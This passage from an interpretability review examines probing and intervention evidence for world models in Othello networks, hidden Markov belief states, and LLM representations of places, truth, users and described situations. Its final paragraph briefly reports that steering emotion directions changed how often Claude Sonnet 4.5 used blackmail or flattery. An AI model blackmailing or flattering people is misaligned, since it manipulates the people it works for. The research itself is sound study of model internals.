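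They also tested individual rules. For each square, they switched off the neurons that seemed to detect one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes the move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. Switching off the neurons therefore had more effect where their pattern was present, as expected, but in about two thirds of those positions the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability.

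The word "heuristics" makes these findings sound more at odds with the idea of a unified board than they are. Legality in Othello is a list of local rules. For instance, a move to C1 is legal if C1 is empty, D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds one of the player's own. Counting every playable square, direction and number of trapped discs gives 960 such patterns. A layer with 2,048 neurons could give each pattern its own neuron and test legality exactly. Singh and colleagues found most neurons of this kind in the fifth and sixth layers, which is what we would expect if later layers use a board that earlier layers have computed.

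Researchers disagree more substantially about whether the earlier layers update the board by exact rules or by shortcuts that sometimes fail, and about whether every prediction goes through the board. Nanda and colleagues found a reason to doubt that every prediction does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the correct board did. This held even when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only a minimal set of squares that would make each move legal. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so a network can do well with simpler rules.

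The network's representation of the board still affects late predictions. When Nanda and colleagues edited it after move 30, errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. But they edited every layer, which could have overridden a separate route from the moves to the prediction. The result shows that the edited representation is enough to control the predictions, but not that the network needs a board representation in ordinary play.

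Several observations would help to separate the two readings:

| Test | If predictions go through one board | If separate shortcuts do much of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the same board by unusual sequences of moves | The decoded board and the predictions stay the same | Errors cluster where a local rule misfires |
| Look at positions where the decoded board is wrong | Predictions follow the wrong board | Predictions are often right anyway |
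| Erase ownership late in the game | Predictions get much worse | Many legal moves survive |

We already have partial evidence on the first test. The random-game network almost always passed the compression test, which favours one board, but the championship network never did. Those histories were a random sample, and a search aimed at known flaws in the local rules, such as the one about A4, would be more demanding.

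The evidence so far suggests that the network trained on random games represents the board mostly accurately, using many local rules to compute the board and choose moves from it, along with shortcuts that matter more late in the game. The board can also be decoded from the network trained on championship games, but that network's behaviour depends heavily on the moves that led to a position.

### Illegal moves that have already happened

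A network could represent the board without representing the rules by which the board changes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules in the random-game network by feeding it illegal moves. Some moves were to occupied squares, some trapped no pieces, and some would have been legal only for the opponent. Linear probes on the fifth layer could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds of illegal move apart.

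The researchers also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures the distance between the activations at successive moves, and flags a move when the distances after it are unusually short compared with those before it. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the detector ranked them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to about 75%.

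This is modest evidence about rules. The network has to work out the legal moves to predict the next one, so it is not surprising that its activations also indicate whether the actual move was legal. The step lengths could simply reflect unfamiliar input, because the training games contained no illegal moves. Cao and colleagues leave causation to future work.

Taken together, the Othello experiments support different verdicts about different states. They apply to the network trained on random games:

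| State | Decodable | Computed | Used | Identified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or occupied | Linearly | No, a linear readout of the moves suffices | Yes, edits have the predicted effect | An approximate direction |
| Mine or yours | Linearly | Yes, including flips | Yes, edits have the predicted effect | An approximate direction |
| Black or white | Nonlinearly | Only as a combination of ownership and turn | Not separately tested | Nothing beyond ownership and turn |
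| Separate codes for squares and labels | By a structured probe | Unclear | Not separately tested | An invertible linear map at best |
| Legality of the latest move | Linearly | Probably | Not tested | Not separated from unfamiliarity |

### Hidden Markov processes: predicting the shape in advance

In Othello, researchers had to guess which labels the network used, and their first guess was wrong. For some random processes, a theory specifies the whole geometry of the representation before anyone looks at the network.

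A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who sees only the tokens usually can't be certain of the hidden state, but can calculate a probability for each one. This list of probabilities is the belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) propose that a network trained to predict the next token will represent belief states.

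One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three hidden states, which we can call Z, O and R according to whether the next token is the zero, the one or the random digit. Before seeing any tokens, an observer gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1:

1. State Z could not have produced it, state O would certainly have produced it, and state R would have produced it half the time.
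2. The joint probabilities are therefore 0 for Z, 1/3 for O and 1/6 for R, which add up to 1/2.
3. The process has since moved on. O leads to R, and R leads to Z, so the new state is R with weight 1/3 or Z with weight 1/6.
4. Dividing by 1/2 gives a belief of 1/3 for Z, 0 for O and 2/3 for R.

In general, if η is the belief written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix with the probabilities of emitting token x and moving to each state, the update is

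η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of the token. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Tokens seen | Z | O | R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Mess3 is a process with three hidden states and three tokens. An observer's belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The belief state geometry is the set of points that an observer can reach, and in Mess3 these points form a fractal.

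Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted an affine map from its 64 last-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely resembled the fractal, and the match improved gradually during training. The match remained close when they fitted the map to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

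### Does prediction force this geometry?

Whether a perfect next-token predictor has to distinguish different beliefs depends on the process. The probability of each next token is always a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) writes these weights as an "emission matrix". If different beliefs always give different next-token probabilities, the predictor has to distinguish them. In Mess3, the distances between next-token predictions closely follow the distances between beliefs, so the fractal there could be the shape of the network's predictions rather than evidence of anything further.

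Even then, prediction does not strictly require a linear encoding of beliefs. By the linear-head theorem, the last hidden layer must be linearly related to the logarithms of the output probabilities, whereas beliefs are linearly related to the probabilities themselves. A linear readout of beliefs therefore does not follow from the theorem alone, though over a small range of probabilities it is hard to distinguish a linear relation to the probabilities from a linear relation to their logarithms.

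In the process with zeros, ones and random digits, by contrast, three of the beliefs in the table give the same next-token probabilities, so a network could predict the next token perfectly without distinguishing them at its last layer. These beliefs differ only in the probabilities they give for later tokens. For example, the chance that the next two tokens are both 0 is one half after "0, 1" but zero after "1, 0".

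*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief, so the belief is enough to predict the entire future. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) goes further, stating that transformers minimising next-token loss "must" represent the distribution over that future. This is too strong if it means that every position has to hold the full distribution. A recurrent network that passes on only its current state has to keep every distinction that will matter later, but a transformer can attend to earlier tokens.

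Training may favor keeping these distinctions in a transformer's intermediate layers, because later positions read those layers and can use a belief already computed there. No later position reads the last layer, so the distinctions can disappear there without making predictions worse.

Shai and colleagues found this pattern with a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token predictions. The beliefs were linearly readable from the concatenated activations of all layers, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This result is much better evidence than the fractal is that the network represents something beyond its next prediction.

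Prediction alone also doesn't determine the format of the representation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that preserves all the information relevant to the future. A spiral-shaped distortion of the triangle would also satisfy this definition. The architecture or training must therefore partly explain why the triangle appears in linear form. One possible cause is attention, which adds up contributions from earlier positions. *Constrained belief updates* interprets attention as moving information within the triangle until the full geometry appears.

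Belief states are linearly decodable from the activations of these small transformers. The fit improved during training, which suggests that the networks learned to compute the belief states, although a comparison with a linear readout of the recent tokens would show how much the networks added. The regressions can't show whether the networks use these belief states. The evidence identifies the belief states for the XOR process up to an affine map, the kind of map the researchers fitted, but for Mess3 it doesn't distinguish belief states from next-token predictions.

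The theory can't apply to Othello without changes. The moves determine the board, so an ideal observer always assigns one board a probability of 1. In the full geometry, each possible board would be a separate corner, and a shape with n such corners needs n − 1 dimensions. The Othello network has only 512 activations per layer, and the game has far more possible boards than that. The network can represent them only by breaking the board into parts, as the square-by-square encoding does.

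## Claims about large language models: places, truth and users

Researchers who study language models have to take the true state from an atlas or human labels instead of calculating it from rules. The text is also full of clues that correlate with the true state, and most disputes about the claims below are about whether a probe has found the state or one of those clues.

### Places

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. They repeated this for places in the United States and in New York City. Nonlinear probes were hardly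 more accurate than linear ones.

A name can give away its location without any knowledge of geography. For example, a name ending in "-grad" probably belongs to eastern Europe. Garg measured how far such clues go by predicting the coordinates from sequences of two to four characters in the name, and used the result as the floor:

| Places | R² from letter sequences | Llama-2-7B probe | Llama-2-70B probe | Share of headroom recovered |
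|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | None that exceeds the error |

Spelling accounts for much of the raw score in the first two rows, but the probes recover most of what spelling doesn't explain. In New York, the smaller model's probe scores below the spelling floor, and the larger model's score lies within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Many names there contain a borough or a number, and the probes may be picking up little else. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, but these scores don't yet show that either model has begun to form one.

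### Does word co-occurrence already contain the map?

Letters are a weak rival explanation. A stronger one is that texts about neighbouring places use similar words, because such places share languages, institutions and weather. Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models* using static word vectors. Each vector summarises which words appear near a given word across a large collection of text, and it is the same in every context. One kind, Wikipedia2Vec, also has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name can have separate vectors.

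| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors of the words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Static vector of the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

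Barenholtz emphasises that the article vectors match Pythia's R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends heavily on the worst errors, so the matching scores make the two seem closer than they are.

R² is also a poor way to distinguish a map from a list of countries. Guessing that each place is at the average position of places in its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any model in the table. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that if a model had a separate direction for each country, a probe could learn to weight each direction by that country's latitude, so the coordinates would come from the probe rather than the model.

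Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out a country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a map. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the continent's average position.

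In a more informative test, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear function of the country label could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, the new probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. They would be zero if the activations encoded only a list of countries, so the activations evidently contain finer geographic information, though it might still be just a longer list, of states and provinces.

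*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why word counts contain a map. It assumes that the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance depends only on the distance between the things they name. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information from Huh and colleagues' idealised world. The dot products of static word vectors approximately reproduce a table of these logarithms, keeping its largest patterns first.

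For the months of the year, the patterns are waves. The first two coordinates of a month are proportional to the cosine and sine of its angle on a circular calendar, so the months form a circle. The next two go round twice as fast, and so on. If co-occurrence fades exponentially with distance, the nth wave has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how slowly it fades, on a scale where the year has length 2. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first. Similar waves run across a map, and a linear probe can approximate latitude by adding them up. The more waves the probe can use, the finer its resolution.

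This may explain why the probes extrapolate badly. A sum of waves that fits latitude across Europe and Asia may not fit it in Africa. The probes' failure on continents left out of their training data is therefore compatible with both a smooth map and a list of regions.

The circle of months also survives the deletion of every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words vary with the seasons. Geography shapes what people write, so a compact summary of their writing will encode geography. Co-occurrence is therefore less of an alternative to the claim about places than it first appears. But the static vectors do show that finding a map with a probe does not establish that the model has gone beyond the statistics of text.

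### Does the model use the coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that track location or date. When they fixed one time neuron at different values, Llama-2-7B changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. For space neurons, they only set the activation to zero and listed the ten contexts where prediction worsened most. One neuron's list was mainly about Europe, and another's was about climate types. Both neurons evidently affect the prediction of words related to geography, but a neuron that represented only "European" would produce the first list without encoding any coordinates.

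Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the encoded location of cities in the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo. The prompt named a city and asked for its country. The researchers changed the city's activations at the twelfth layer in 80 small steps, towards or away from the point where a probe would predict the city's true coordinates. Steps towards that point raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, and steps away from it lowered accuracy almost to zero.

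They suggest that the model already had nearly all the spatial information it could use, so only removing some could make much difference. That is possible, but 80 steps in a harmful direction may push activations far from anything the later layers normally receive. The model would then fail whether or not it used coordinates.

The more specific prediction is that moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires should change the answer to "Argentina". Chen and colleagues tested this with a separate classifier trained to name the country from the last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. The result is encouraging, but it describes the classifier's output rather than the text the model produces.

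A weak effect at one layer doesn't rule out use at another. In the pretrained models that Jiang studied, the layer where a variable was easiest to read was never the layer where erasing it did the most damage. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026), De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues copied activations from prompts about a place "near" a city into prompts that gave a distance in miles. This shifted Gemma 2 2B's predictions of the city, most strongly for distances of several hundred miles. The model therefore reacts to stated distances, but the experiment didn't test whether it has coordinates for the places.

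Linear probes can decode a place's location from Llama-2's activations, both across the world and within the United States, and they do so much better than the spelling of the place's name alone would allow. The evidence that the models use coordinates is weak, and nobody has shown that they represent coordinates rather than a sufficiently fine hierarchy of regions.

### Truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected short statements that are plainly true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". To find where Llama-2-13B might represent whether a statement is true, they gave it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to label the statement true or false. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, one position and layer at a time. Activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and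 just before the answer strongly affected the label. Those at the end of the statement seemed most likely to represent truth, so Marks and Tegmark trained their probes there.

Marks and Tegmark's preferred probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. In the earlier example of a layer with activations (y + n, n), this method gives (1, 0), the direction that the earlier probe's weights didn't reveal. They report that directions found this way classify about as well as those from ordinary classifiers and have more effect on the model's output.

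High accuracy on one type of statement can still be very weak evidence about what a model represents. In an extreme case, Garg's text classifier saw only short sequences of words and characters, yet it was right 99% of the time on "larger than" statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and 97% of the time on "smaller than" statements. It could do this by learning that a "larger than" statement is usually true if it starts with "ninety" and usually false if it contains "than ninety". A probe can score only slightly higher than this classifier, so its accuracy on these statements would be little evidence that the model represents more than such patterns in the text.

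Transfer to another subject is a better test, because wording learned from numbers is no help with Spanish vocabulary:

| Training statements | Test statements | Text classifier | Probe, 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
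| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect something more general than wording. The last two show that a probe can easily detect something else instead. A probe that is wrong 93% of the time has detected a real pattern, in this case probably whether the first number is larger.

Marks and Tegmark's explanation accounts for both halves of the table. Suppose the activations are (t, 3c), where t is whether the statement is true and c is whether the city and country are closely associated, each coded as ±1. The factor of 3 makes association vary more than truth. In statements without "not", t and c are always equal, so subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives the direction (1, 3). In statements with "not", c = −t, so the probe's score is t − 9t = −8t and every answer is wrong.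 If the training data include both kinds of statement, the association averages out and the direction is (1, 0).

The same reasoning shows that the model has computed whether these statements are true. Their truth is an XOR of association and negation, up to labelling. If a layer represented only association and negation, the average activations for true and false statements in the mixed data would be identical, and the probe would have no direction.

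For the 70B model, the truth of statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model gave to the text, but the correlation was −0.63 for statements containing "not". A probe that works on both kinds of statement can't be detecting probability, which makes probability a less plausible alternative explanation for its success.

### One truth direction or many?

Later studies disagree about how widely a truth direction generalizes. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts a finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that even simple statements require a second direction, for whether the statement is affirmative or negated. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on seven data sets. The probes' directions were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, and the probes transferred poorly between tasks. Training on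 a mixture of tasks did not fix the problem.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also found poor transfer between pairs of domains, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well. The two results are compatible, because doing well on every domain in the training data is easier than generalising to a new one. A joint probe could work by adding up separate directions, as a latitude probe could add up directions for individual countries. Ying and colleagues also used erasure to isolate directions that serve all domains, a few domains or only one.

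Right angles are weak evidence because a change of coordinates can create or remove them. Ying and colleagues used a cosine that accounts for the spread of the activations, and it predicted transfer between domains with an R² of 0.98.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer transformer to show one way a model trained to predict text could come to encode truth. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what comes next. The toy model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line. This account suggests another rival interpretation, since a direction for "reliable source" would be nearly as useful in such data as one for truth. Distinguishing the two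 would require false statements from reliable sources.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use their representations of truth by intervening on the activations, and made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered models along a related direction for answer correctness. In Qwen2-7B, moving from the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 new questions, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Five other models showed effects at least 4 points beyond the controls. Ying and colleagues found that domain-specific directions steer better than general ones, which suggests that the models rely more on the specific ones.

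For simple factual statements, larger models compute whether a statement is true, encode the result linearly and respond when someone changes that encoding. The evidence doesn't identify a single truth variable that covers every subject and every kind of falsehood, and it gives some reason to doubt that one exists.

### Searching for truth without labels

Labels limit what a probe can find, because people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". Exactly one of the two should be true. The method looks for a readout whose probabilities for the two statements, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

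(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rules out the trivial solution in which both probabilities are always one half.

A perfect truth detector has zero loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary other features satisfy the same conditions. To see why, take any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether the city's name begins with P. Set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if it does, and the other way round if it doesn't:

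| Question | Truth detector, p⁺ and p⁻ | Letter detector, p⁺ and p⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Lima in Peru? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Prague in Canada? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Every pair adds up to 1 and contains a zero, so both detectors have a loss of zero. Adding more questions would not distinguish them, because the letter detector has zero loss on every question. Swapping the two probabilities in every pair also leaves the loss unchanged, so a detector of truth and a detector of falsehood get the same loss.

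This is the same kind of failure as the spiral in nonlinear ICA, where a scrambled account fitted the data as well as the true one. Requiring a linear readout may still leave many of the rivals. To reverse its output between "yes" and "no", the letter detector needs the XOR of the letter and the answer, which a linear readout can find only if the activations contain a direction for it. Language models often do contain such directions, if Marks's observation about XORs is right. Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that unsupervised methods picked out whichever feature was most prominent, even when that wasn't knowledge.

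They expect other methods to have the same problem. A model writing as a fictional character may encode what the character believes, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own. To tell the two sets of beliefs apart, a researcher would need questions on which they differ and would have to know which answers are the model's and which are the character's.

### The person in the conversation

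Chatbots may also represent the person they are talking to. Garg recounts that in 2024 Chen, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Their reading probes used activations that followed a question about the user, while their control probes, meant for steering the model, used activations from the end of the user's message.

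The rival here is again the text. Garg trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations:

| Attribute | Most common label | Text classifier | Reading probe | Control probe | Text classifier on another model's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | No data |
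| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The classifier does about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes, although it has no information about the world beyond its training conversations. It can do this because the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, and the models wrote that attribute into what the user said. Accuracy is lower when the classifier is trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's (last column), so some of the clues were probably specific to the model that wrote the conversations.

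Llama may still have a model of its user, but these conversations leave so little headroom that the probes could not have shown one. A fairer data set would keep the attribute out of the wording or include conflicting clues, such as a user who mentions being 70 but writes like a teenager. A probe for age should then follow the stated age, while a probe for style should follow the writing.

Steering could show, as probe scores can't, that the model uses something in the age direction. The evidence would be that an edit along that direction changed which holiday the model recommends for a request with no clues about age. The model might still be using writing style rather than age, since people of different ages write differently and a model could base its advice on style alone. The probe accuracies so far show that the attributes can be decoded, but not that the model computed them.

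### Situations described in a text

Places keep the same coordinates across texts, but a character in a story can move a key from a drawer to a pocket in one sentence. Tracking such changes is more like tracking an Othello board than representing fixed coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark cite early evidence of this from 2021, when Li, Nye and Andreas found that a linear readout of a language model's activations could recover the changing properties and relations of things in a text.

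Several newer studies combine decoding with interventions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to find a three-dimensional subspace for the positions of objects in a described scene. The researchers then added a vector for a direction such as "right" to the activations at the final token and asked the model where the object was. The answer often matched the added direction, though less often for "behind" and "in front of". They conclude that the model uses the spatial representation.

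That conclusion seems premature, because the model prepares its answer at the final token, and the answer is a direction word. The vector may only have made the word "right" more likely. A stricter test would move the lamp to the other side of the chair and ask about the lamp and the table, so that the correct answer is a word the edit doesn't directly promote.

Interventions can work even when decoding is weaker. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that probes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct explained at most 40% of the variance in spatial variables, but that copying middle-layer activations reliably shifted the output towards the situation they came from. The features for relations, orientation and coordinates overlapped little, and the encodings faded quickly. This looks more like several temporary encodings for different tasks than one map of the scene.

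*Context Is King* (2026) has the cleanest test of use. The researchers gave Gemma-31B a context that put the days of the week in a scrambled order, then replaced the activations for one day with those for another. Suppose the new order runs Tuesday, Friday, Monday, and the question is which day follows Tuesday. If Friday's activations replace Tuesday's, a model using the scrambled order should answer "Monday", while one using the ordinary calendar should answer "Saturday". Across 42 ordered pairs of days and two scrambled orders, the model's answers followed the order set in the context.

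The swap carried the identity of the day, and later computation applied the order to it. This is good evidence that the model uses both the identity and the order. The swap doesn't show how the order is encoded or, as the researchers themselves note, which direction in the activations carries it.

A described situation also includes the characters' feelings. Barenholtz reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion, and computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. Without access to those stories, Barenholtz applied static word vectors to similar ones about twelve emotions. Given a story with a certain emotion and one without it, the vectors ranked the first higher 84% to 88% of the time. Stories that avoid the word "grief" can still mention funerals and tears, so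 success on such stories is little evidence that a model represents grief itself.

The Claude study also tested whether its directions affect behaviour. They changed how often the model used blackmail or flattery, which static vectors can't explain. But this effect doesn't settle whether a direction encodes what a character feels or the mood of the whole passage. Stories in which a cheerful narrator describes a desperate man would distinguish the two.
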